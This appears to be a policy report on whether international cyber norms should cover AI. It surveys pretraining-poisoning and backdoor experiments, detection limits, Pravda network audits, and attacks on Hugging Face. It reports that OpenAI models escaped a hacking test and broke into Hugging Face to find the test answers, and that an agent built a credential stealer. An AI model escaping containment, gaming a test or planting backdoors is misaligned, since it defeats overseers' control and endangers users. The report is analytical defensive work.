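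In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data that was 0.1 per cent poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. The figures for the smaller agents were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest agent was only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer checking general ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

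This took far more than 250 documents, since a share of 0.1 per cent meant roughly 500,000. When the team cut the number to 2,500 in a single training run, the rare-string backdoor still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The small numbers of documents that were enough to produce gibberish do not seem to be enough to control an agent dependably.

Graf and colleagues instead tried to shift models' opinions without a trigger, by planting text that favoured one name in a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the planted name in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training nearly closed the gap, to 54.0 against 51.3 per cent. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect after this training, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

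One possible explanation is that ordinary training examples constantly involve a model's general behavior but almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so they correct distortions in that behavior without removing the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain their size trend differently, suggesting that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. Under either explanation, narrow backdoors may well last longer than broad distortions.

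The evidence here for models above 13 billion parameters comes from fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned examples to change how models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters treated 30 public figures, and the attack worked for more of them on the largest model. Size alone does not seem to protect a model. But an attacker who can reach fine-tuning data has already overcome much of the difficulty of poisoning the web.

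### Detection and removal

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. The method relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their poisoned data. It extracts text from the model, looks for suspicious phrases, and ranks them as possible triggers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor but does not work on proprietary models. It may also miss some backdoors in open ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 samples drawn from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with it.

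*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on about 800 fine-tuned, backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The inspector had full access to the weights but no training data and no clean model for comparison. Automated searches that optimise a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other phrases that broke the model's safety training. A simpler method, trying some 24,000 candidate words in turn, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real inspector could not count on. No method found every backdoor, though some poisoned models could be detected because they had become easy to manipulate in general.

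Evidence on whether further clean training removes backdoors is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers is better, switched off a backdoor from the previous stage of fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted in pretraining, the initial stage on web text. That backdoor's success rate fell from 92.0 to 91.3 per cent. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining weakened their language-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

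*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes removing backdoors from deployed models as an unsolved problem. A developer who discovers poisoned data after release may have to retrain from an earlier version or from scratch. The paper proposes rewriting the data before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps a document's meaning.

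### Shared datasets as a common point of failure

Many developers start from the same web archive, Common Crawl. According to Graf and colleagues, it supplies 97 per cent of the available documents in the open training dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, FineWeb and DCLM. It also supplied most of the pretraining data for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* drew on it too. A single planted page could therefore end up in the training data of models built by otherwise unconnected developers in several countries. In this respect, web data resembles the internet's core more closely than any single model does.

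The resemblance has limits, because developers filter the same pages differently. When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through three public sets of filters, 0.1 per cent survived one, 13.0 per cent another and 50.8 per cent the third. A public filter for code accepted 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 per cent of genuine code, although two-thirds of the Poison Fountain samples that the researchers checked by hand contained errors. These filters check whether a document looks normal, not whether it is correct.

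The risk of a shared failure is therefore greatest where developers reuse a finished dataset such as FineWeb, or where their filters miss the same poisoned content. None of these studies followed one poisoned dataset into several developers' models, so how far the damage would spread can only be inferred.

### What the experiments cannot show about commercial models

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data. Their figure of 250 is therefore the number of poisoned documents left after filtering, and an attacker would have to publish many more. How many more depends on the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues used one public set of filters, Zhang and colleagues used four, and none of them tested a commercial developer's private system.

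A commercial pipeline could be much stricter. The JoyAI developers scored documents on criteria including factual accuracy and coherence, and kept only those that scored highly. They also added large amounts of synthetic data. Such scoring might catch text full of mistakes but might miss a plausible document that links a trigger to a response. Many developers also give high-quality data extra weight late in training, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this affects poison planted earlier.

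It is also uncertain whether results for one behaviour apply to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against inferring that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data from the fact that a backdoor can make a model output gibberish. An absence of public reports would not show that commercial models are safe, because a company has little reason to announce that it found poison in its data and may also have missed it.

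### Applying the five questions

Common Crawl and FineWeb are clearly public, since anyone may download them. A company's private training set is not, although a model trained on it may be open to everyone.

The lapsed-domain method harms a dataset's integrity by changing what it delivers after its makers have finished it. When an attacker plants a web page instead, Common Crawl works as designed and stores the page exactly as it appeared. The harm first shows up in the trained model, which no longer behaves as its makers expect. A norm that protected only datasets could miss attacks that use planted pages, so it would have to cover models too.

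Whether the harm is general and substantial depends on what the poison does and how many models absorb it.

| | One widely used model | Many models that share a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow backdoor | Dormant for most users, but possibly severe for those who meet the trigger | The flaw spreads widely while the harm may still fall on one target |
| Broad loss of quality | General, though the developer would probably notice and return to an earlier version | The clearest breach of the norm, but not shown in these experiments |

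A backdoor's reach depends on how often people encounter its trigger. Anthropic gives the example of someone placing a gibberish trigger on websites so that models become unusable when they retrieve those pages. This would be a nuisance if done on a few sites, but could damage general availability if done on thousands of popular ones. Backdoors also vary in severity, since an agent that runs an attacker's program could ruin its user's business, whereas a shift of less than three percentage points in a model's preference for Boeing would hardly count as substantial.

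These experiments make narrow backdoors the most plausible form of poisoning, and the Commission's norm covers that form least well, unless the word "general" in the norm applies only to availability.

A model that responds to an odd phrase in the same harmful way every time is unlikely to have learned this by accident, which suggests intent. But on the strict reading of intent, a state that poisons a shared dataset to reach one health ministry would not intend the wider damage, even if it could foresee it. Poison Fountain's developer, by contrast, offers poisoned data to any crawler, so broad harm to AI models appears to be the aim, but nobody has measured whether the data causes any. Website owners who use Poison Fountain could also reply that they are defending their own pages against uninvited crawlers.

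## The Pravda network and content planted for chatbots

The experiments on small numbers of poisoned documents took place in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, the best-known possible case of state-linked poisoning is Pravda (Russian for "truth"), a network of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages and attract few readers. Its operators post articles on their own sites, where crawlers and search engines find them, and don't break into anyone else's systems. It is therefore debatable whether they are damaging AI models or only publishing propaganda.

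### The network and its audience

Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign influence online, described the network in February 2024. According to Danshyna, in *Don't ask ChatGPT*, it traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea owned by Yevhen Shevchenko. *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), a joint investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, also identified TigerWeb and noted links between its owner and the Russian-backed authorities in Crimea. These findings do not show that the Kremlin directs the network, but the Commission's norm would not require such proof, since it covers private actors as well as states that knowingly allow damage.

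The sites publish only material that software has copied from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translated. The usual estimate of their output, more than 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group's researchers extrapolated it from the number of articles on ten of 97 sites over 48 hours. The figure is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied over half the sample. It is probably also too low, since the sample excluded the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. CheckFirst has since collected more than 15 million articles from 88 websites in 47 languages.

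The American Sunlight Project suspects that the operators built the network to flood language models, a tactic it calls LLM grooming. The sites have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, and The Decoder put one site's traffic at under 1,000 visitors a day. These facts suggest that the operators care little about human readers, but low-cost automation would also explain them. The project also says the operators may simply want to saturate the internet, or to make claims more believable by repeating them on many apparently separate sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) adds that the English site gives crawlers a full directory of its pages. This is better evidence that the content is meant for machines, although site owners also publish such directories to attract ordinary search engines.

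The clearest statements of intent to influence chatbots come from people with no established role in Pravda. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on 73 leaked papers from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned imitation Wikipedias and some 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to influence chatbots, and set up at least three of the imitation sites before a hosting company blocked them. So at least one Kremlin contractor has tried to plant content for chatbots, as researchers suspect Pravda of doing.

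Pravda links have also reached Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counts 1,907 of them on 1,672 pages in 44 languages, with 79 per cent in the Russian and Ukrainian editions and only 133 links in English. The investigators suspected a deliberate effort to shape the historical record, but they did not establish who had added the links. Many of the Ukrainian pages document Russian military losses, which a Kremlin editor would be unlikely to publicise, and some contributors probably just found a convenient source. A link doesn't put the linked article's text into a model's training data, though it may lead search engines and crawlers to rate the site as more reputable.

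### What the audits found

Much of the alarm about Pravda goes back to a finding that leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 of these stories (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a failure rate of 24 per cent in May, counting failures to respond as well as repeated falsehoods.

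Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five concerned obscure claims that closely matched Pravda stories. No answer about the well-known claims cited Pravda. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when a topic has few reliable sources, which they call a data void, and found little sign that grooming had worked.

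Their figures give another reason for caution. Only four of the answers that cited Pravda used it to support a falsehood, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a cited Pravda page. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Pravda may still have influenced these answers, since a chatbot can absorb a claim in training or read a page without citing it, but not every pro-Kremlin answer can be attributed to the network.

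Three audits from 2026 looked beyond Pravda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. They asked about each narrative twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises the second audit, a study for the British think tank Demos that examined the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that poses as a human rights group. The Demos team drew 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles (Euronews, 2026). The Global Disinformation Index commissioned the third audit, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

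| Audit | Systems and questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, 15 false Pravda stories | 33% of answers repeated the falsehood |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots, 13 questions, 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim; 8% cited Pravda |
| NPR, July 2026 | Six chatbots, 30 questions on 15 narratives | About 75% debunked the falsehood |
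| Miller, 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers | 16.6% served the operation's aim; another 30.9% used its claims without flagging the source |
| GDI, October 2026 | Two models, 128 answers each on contested claims | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, often with a warning |

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of topic. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR asked about stories that had spread widely, such as the false claim that Ukraine had shelled its own historic monastery, which every chatbot rejected. GDI asked about claims covered almost exclusively by Russian sources, such as Russia's supposed capture of the village of Volnoye.

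The wording of the questions also matters. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing the full set. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, similarly criticises Demos, arguing that a chatbot asked leading questions about invented stories will sometimes answer as if the stories were true. That complaint is fair, though people who have already come across a rumour often ask leading questions.

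Auditors also differ in what they count as a failure. When GDI's researchers asked about Volnoye, Claude repeated the claim but attributed it to Russia's defence ministry and warned that it had found no independent confirmation. Counting only answers that presented a claim as true lowers GDI's rates from about 70 per cent to roughly 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral. Alyukov and colleagues say NewsGuard's count mixed false claims that chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation. NPR did not count an answer as a successful debunking if it affirmed the falsehood first and added doubts several paragraphs later.

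Because of these differences, the figures of 33 per cent in 2025 and about 25 per cent in 2026 can't show a trend. The audits are broadly consistent, though, if chatbots usually handle prominent falsehoods well and are much less reliable on obscure ones. That would also narrow the dispute over grooming. A data void explains why a chatbot picks up a page, but it doesn't rule out that someone planted the page on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies everything, including stories that Western media cover heavily.

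### Search results and training data

These audits probably measure mostly retrieval, and none of them isolates what a model learned in training. DFRLab tried to do so in a 2026 investigation, starting with Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of about two billion items, they would make up only one in 50,000. The share could be much larger on a subject that few others write about.

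The investigators then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, the opening of known articles to see whether it would complete them. It reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from another Russian operation's site, but the model reproduced nothing from them, so a model doesn't necessarily learn text that is in the archive.

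This method could not test Pravda itself, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab nonetheless says that training data "has already been compromised". That is true of the archive, but nobody has shown that a model memorised a Pravda article, let alone that one changed the views a chatbot expresses. Even a model that can recite an article when given its first sentence may not tell users that the article's claims are true.

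### Does planted content damage a model?

According to Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, a poisoner only has to manipulate "what the model learns to trust" and does not need to hack anything. Hershkovitz treats Pravda as a case of poisoning. Ordinary propaganda has to persuade its readers, whereas this material can affect people who never see the original page and trust the system that summarises it. If integrity means that a system behaves as its makers and users expect, a chatbot loses some integrity when it reports that a village has fallen while Ukraine still holds it.

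A case from the internet's public core supports part of this argument. Pakistan's YouTube block spread abroad because foreign networks accepted a false routing announcement, without anyone breaking into their equipment. The norm would still have covered the outage if Pakistan had intended it, so the absence of a break-in does not by itself exclude AI cases from the norm.

But engineers can check a routing announcement against a register of who holds which addresses, and there is no such register for claims about who shelled a monastery. Developers connect chatbots to the open web knowing that it contains lies, so a chatbot that retrieves one is working as designed, even if the result is bad. Miller considers planting content for chatbots a serious threat, but writes that it works "without touching the model at all". Companies also pay specialists to make their pages more likely to be used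 by chatbots, in an industry with more than 50 identifiable firms. It would be hard to call Pravda's method an attack on integrity without saying the same of theirs.

The view that this is propaganda seems stronger for retrieval, because the chatbot's files stay the same and the developer can often correct the answer quickly. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Training is less clear-cut, because the falsehood may become part of the weights. Yet every training document affects the weights, and a false news article does so in the same way as a true one. Content designed to exploit the learning process itself, such as a trigger phrase for a backdoor, would distinguish poisoning from propaganda, but nobody has reported finding any in Pravda's articles.

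The case is weak on the other questions too. Chatbots are public, and the operators may well intend to influence them. But the harm occurs only if someone asks a specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards fail. NPR found that chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. On that evidence, planted content has not made chatbots less reliable than the web they draw on. The harm is not general, and on average it is not substantial, though it could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to return to a village like Volnoye.

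### The free-expression objection

A ban broad enough to cover the Pravda network would have to prohibit people from publishing false or slanted material that they hope AI systems will repeat. Governments could use such a rule against speech they dislike. An exiled newspaper that reports on a president's corruption also hopes that chatbots will find its articles, and the president's government could call those articles poison. Russia has already tried to turn the term "public core" into an argument for state control of the internet. Alyukov and colleagues cite research showing that alarm about disinformation can increase public support for repressive policies.

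Ordinary people plant falsehoods too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that posts misinformation for AI companies to collect. One such effort briefly led DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Some of this is a protest against companies that take people's writing without asking, but a government could easily group it with foreign sabotage.

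Influencing a model is not always harmful. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. A fact-checker who writes articles for that purpose is doing what Pravda's operators are accused of, but with more accurate content. To distinguish between the two, someone would have to decide which claims are true, and in a UN forum governments would make that decision.

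Supporters of a broad ban could reply that a norm of state behaviour restrains states, not citizens, and they could limit the ban to governments that hide their role. This would protect the Reddit users, at least in principle, but it would also cover more countries than its supporters might like. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes how a marketing firm working for Israel's government invented an American think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The institute put out over 100 reports in just over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Limiting the ban to covert state action would also fail to protect the exiled newspaper if it had a foreign grant and a government was willing to call its journalists foreign agents. Narrowing who falls under the ban therefore answers only part of the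 objection, and it is safer to narrow the conduct that the ban covers.

### Where the line could be drawn

A narrower ban could cover altering someone else's data, models or accounts without permission, and publishing material designed to give a model hidden behaviour, even on the publisher's own site. A trigger phrase followed by an attacker's code gives human readers no information about the world, so a ban on planting it would suppress very little speech. The ban would not cover claims that people can read and dispute, whether or not they are true.

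| Conduct by a state | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a developer's systems to change training data | Yes | It alters someone else's data |
| Buying a lapsed domain to replace pictures in an existing dataset | Yes | It changes what the dataset's makers selected |
| Publishing pages that carry a backdoor trigger | Yes | The text targets the learning process |
| Republishing propaganda on its own sites, as Pravda does | No | It makes claims that people can dispute |
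| Publishing reports through a fake think tank | No | It is deceptive, but the reports are still claims |

Wikipedia is a harder case because anyone may edit it. A state would violate the norm if it hijacked an editor's account or inserted a trigger, but not if it added a slanted sentence through an ordinary account, even if it timed the edit to enter a snapshot used for training. Volume is also hard to judge. Millions of copies of one claim might distort what a model learns without any trigger, but large news agencies also distribute the same text to thousands of sites, and no experiment has shown where to set a threshold.

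This line would leave the best-known candidate for state-linked poisoning outside the ban. Governments and developers would have to deal with it by other means, such as sanctions, better coverage of neglected topics and lists of sites for chatbots to ignore. Such lists may not be enough. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the sites almost disappeared from its results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 and 13 out of 34).

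The ban would also not cover influence that involves no planting. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models answer questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and a similar pattern holds for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers link this to state control of the media. A government that dominates what people publish in its language can influence a model's answers without trying to poison its training data.

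## Hugging Face and other model hubs

Model hubs look like the closest AI counterpart to the internet's naming and certificate systems, because someone who broke into one could change AI systems' files, and programs around the world would automatically download the altered versions. Pravda's operators, by contrast, publish on their own websites and don't alter those files. Hubs resemble the naming system more closely than the certificate system, and users could probably manage without a hub for much longer than without DNS.

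### How a hub works

The OECD's AI observatory, in a background note titled *Hugging Face*, describes the site as a central repository for sharing and versioning models and datasets. A model reaches its users in five steps:

1. A publisher opens an account and creates a repository. Its name combines the account and the model, as in "Qwen/Qwen2-7B".
2. The publisher uploads the weights, some settings, a file that splits text into tokens and sometimes program code.
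3. The hub stores the files and records every later change as a new version with its own identifier.
4. A user's program asks for the model by name. Unless the user has specified a version, the hub sends the newest one.
5. The program saves the files on the user's machine and loads the model. Next time it usually reuses the saved copy, unless the hub has a newer one.

The last two steps need little human attention. Some companies' test systems fetch a model again whenever a programmer changes the code, and the observatory uses a program to collect its data from the site.

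In the fourth step, a hub does much the same job as DNS, since whoever controls a name decides what its users receive. But DNS only supplies addresses, while a hub also stores the files, so an intruder could replace a popular model without changing its name. Users can guard against this by requesting a specific version by its identifier. The hub calculates the identifier from the version's contents, so a changed file results in a different one.

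The comparison with certificates is looser. Browsers warn users if a website's certificate is missing or wrong. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified and lets publishers sign their changes, but the usual loading software accepts unsigned models. Hubs also lack the single root of the domain name system. Each assigns its own names, so the same name can lead to different files on two hubs.

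### Size and concentration

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) write that Hugging Face has been the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019. It grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By the end of November 2026, it had more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces (small applications that run on the site). The November figures come from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report.

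Few of these models are widely used. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) found that about half had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten accounted for 24.8 per cent of that group's downloads. The most downloaded, with 255.4 million, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that search software can compare their meanings.

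Download counts exaggerate the number of people involved, because one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. They still suggest where widespread harm could begin. An attacker who altered a routine component like all-MiniLM-L6-v2 might degrade searches in many unrelated products, whose users have never heard of the component and would not know it was the cause.

### Intrusions and malicious uploads

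On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had obtained some users' secrets, such as the keys that programs use to log in. It cancelled some of those keys. The disclosure concerned credentials, not altered models, but an intruder with the right key could replace a publisher's files.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that carried malicious code. The models were saved in pickle, a Python file format that can run commands when a program opens it. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. Anyone who loaded one would have given an outside computer control of their machine. Hugging Face removed both within a day, and ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the method than a finished attack.

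That September, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, another security company, described a weakness in how Hugging Face names models. If a publisher deleted its account, someone else could register the same account name, and programs that still used the old model's name would download the new owner's files. The researchers used this to run their own code in test deployments on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, which offered models from Hugging Face. The method is much the same as buying an expired domain to change the images in a dataset. The demonstration did not attack real users, but it is good evidence that a hub works as a naming system and has the same weaknesses.

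The most serious known intrusion happened in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder collected credentials, moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend, and reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it checked that its published software was clean.

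Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose it was. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards turned off, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI did not want to damage the hub, and the evidence suggests that the models were pursuing a narrow goal. A norm that covers only intended damage would not apply to such an accident, even if it had corrupted public models.

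Criminals more often upload fakes and wait for people to download them. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported on many counterfeit models that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

The following month, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories had found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The title counts every download as a victim, but the true number is probably lower because some people never open the files they download. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of the model files. The attacker later changed the template that software applies to every prompt,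 so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises findings by the security company JFrog on another set of fakes, which appeared on 24 November. An AI agent had built a credential stealer disguised as a Llama model and published its own passwords by testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. These numbers are tiny compared with three million models, but they exclude anything that scans fail to recognise.

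Attackers can also exploit the software used with the models. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run code. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three more flaws in the company's library for image-generating models. These let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this.

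Attackers have also compromised AI software directly. In March 2026 they published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to many AI services, and stole credentials from machines that installed them. Security researchers linked this to a criminal group called TeamPCP. A week later, a similar attack hit axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and Google attributed it to North Korean hackers. The axios attack is the only one of these cases that investigators have publicly tied to a state, though axios is neither a hub nor AI software. It shows that a state will corrupt a shared package used worldwide, apparently without much concern for who else is affected.

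### Could users manage without Hugging Face?

People in China have needed a workaround to reach Hugging Face since 2023, yet the country's AI industry has flourished. By Hugging Face's own count, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the year before its spring report. Developers in China use mirror sites, which copy files from the hub, or ModelScope, a rival hub run by Alibaba. Users can point the loading software at a mirror by changing one setting.

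*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) lists 68,736 models on ModelScope, about 4 per cent as many as the 1,699,968 on Hugging Face. But if 200 models account for half of Hugging Face's downloads, a replacement with a few thousand well-chosen models could meet most of the demand. People who use specialised models that nobody has copied would lose access to them.

Users who have already downloaded a model can keep running it. Hugging Face benefited from this during the July intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the attacker's commands with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

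Moving would be harder for large publishers. Hugging Face has agreed to expand the storage of Ai2, the American research institute behind Olmo 3, to nearly two petabytes. Copying two petabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six months. Ai2's models and datasets have been downloaded from the hub more than 50 million times since spring 2024, so a replacement would also have to handle a lot of traffic.

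An outage would therefore be most disruptive in the first hours or days, before people redirected their automated systems. It would be a serious nuisance, but most users would recover faster than from a DNS failure.

Spare copies give much less protection against corruption, because a mirror copies poisoned files along with clean ones. Mirrors are also targets themselves. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a product that kept local copies of software packages.

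### How far signing and scanning help

A scanner looks for dangerous content in a file. A digital signature shows who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it since. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signed files, hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents) and labels that record where a model came from, all of which are established practice in software security. It also warns that an adapter, a small add-on file, can change a model's behaviour without changing the main weights. A signature that covers only the weights would not detect an altered adapter.

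If users' software checked signatures, an intruder who replaced a file on the hub would also need the publisher's signing key. This would make tampering harder, but it would not help if the publisher had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data and then signed it.

Redistribution also makes models harder to verify. Developers without company backing accounted for 39 per cent of downloads in 2025, and many of them compress or adapt other people's models to run on ordinary computers. The original signature no longer matches the altered file, so users have to trust whoever altered it.

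Hugging Face scans uploads with its own tools and those of several security companies, but researchers keep finding ways past them. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) found that hub scanners missed some malicious models that misused ordinary functions of TensorFlow, a common AI library. *ShadowPickle* (2026) presents more ways to hide code in pickle files. Real attackers get through too. The agent that JFrog caught uploaded a second model under a new account name five hours after the first, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning.

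One response is to run a model in isolation and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a detector that does this, and its developers reported four real malware samples to Hugging Face. Another response is to use safetensors, a newer file format that stores only numbers and so, unlike pickle, cannot run commands.

All of these measures target malicious code. A backdoor in the weights is not code in this sense, and saving the model in the safetensors format does not remove it. The tests on deliberately poisoned models found that inspectors with full access to the weights still miss some backdoors. Hubs are getting better at protecting users' computers, but they can do little yet about a model that loads safely and then gives corrupted answers.

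### Corruption, blocking and sanctions

A state could interfere with a hub by corrupting it for everyone, by blocking it at home, or by ordering the company that runs it to refuse certain foreigners. All three would affect a plainly public system, but the answers to the other four questions differ from case to case.

| | Corrupting the hub | Blocking it at home | Denying access through sanctions or export rules |
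|---|---|---|---|
| Availability or integrity harmed? | Integrity, or availability if the hub goes down | Availability in one country | Availability for the countries or people named |
| General? | Yes, if it affects popular models or the loading software | Disputed | Not usually |
| Substantial? | Probably, though a brief outage might not be | Less so where mirrors work | Less so where people can make copies first |
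| Intended? | Yes, unless the state wanted to reach only one target | Yes | Yes |

A state that secretly replaced the most popular models with damaged versions would breach the norm under any interpretation. This would be a clearer breach than planting documents in web data, because the state would be altering someone else's finished files, which the existing download system would then deliver. Nobody is known to have done this.

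Replacing one model to reach one ministry is harder to classify, for the same reason as the narrow backdoor. But even a narrow attack on a hub could do wide damage once people found out, as the DigiNotar break-in did. If users learned that an intruder could have replaced files on Hugging Face, they might have to check or discard everything they downloaded while the intruder had access. Under the strict reading of intent, the attacker would not be responsible for that wider harm, which seems a good reason to prefer the looser reading for hubs.

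Complaints about a government blocking a hub at home fit better under the existing norm on human rights (E), because the hub stays intact for everyone else. The Commission defined general availability by the effect on "the general population", so a supporter of the norm could argue that one country's population is enough, as in a national internet shutdown. But losing one website is a much smaller harm than losing the internet, and China's experience suggests that developers can work around it. Including domestic blocking would also put China in breach from the first day, and China has already objected to the term "public core" in the UN talks.

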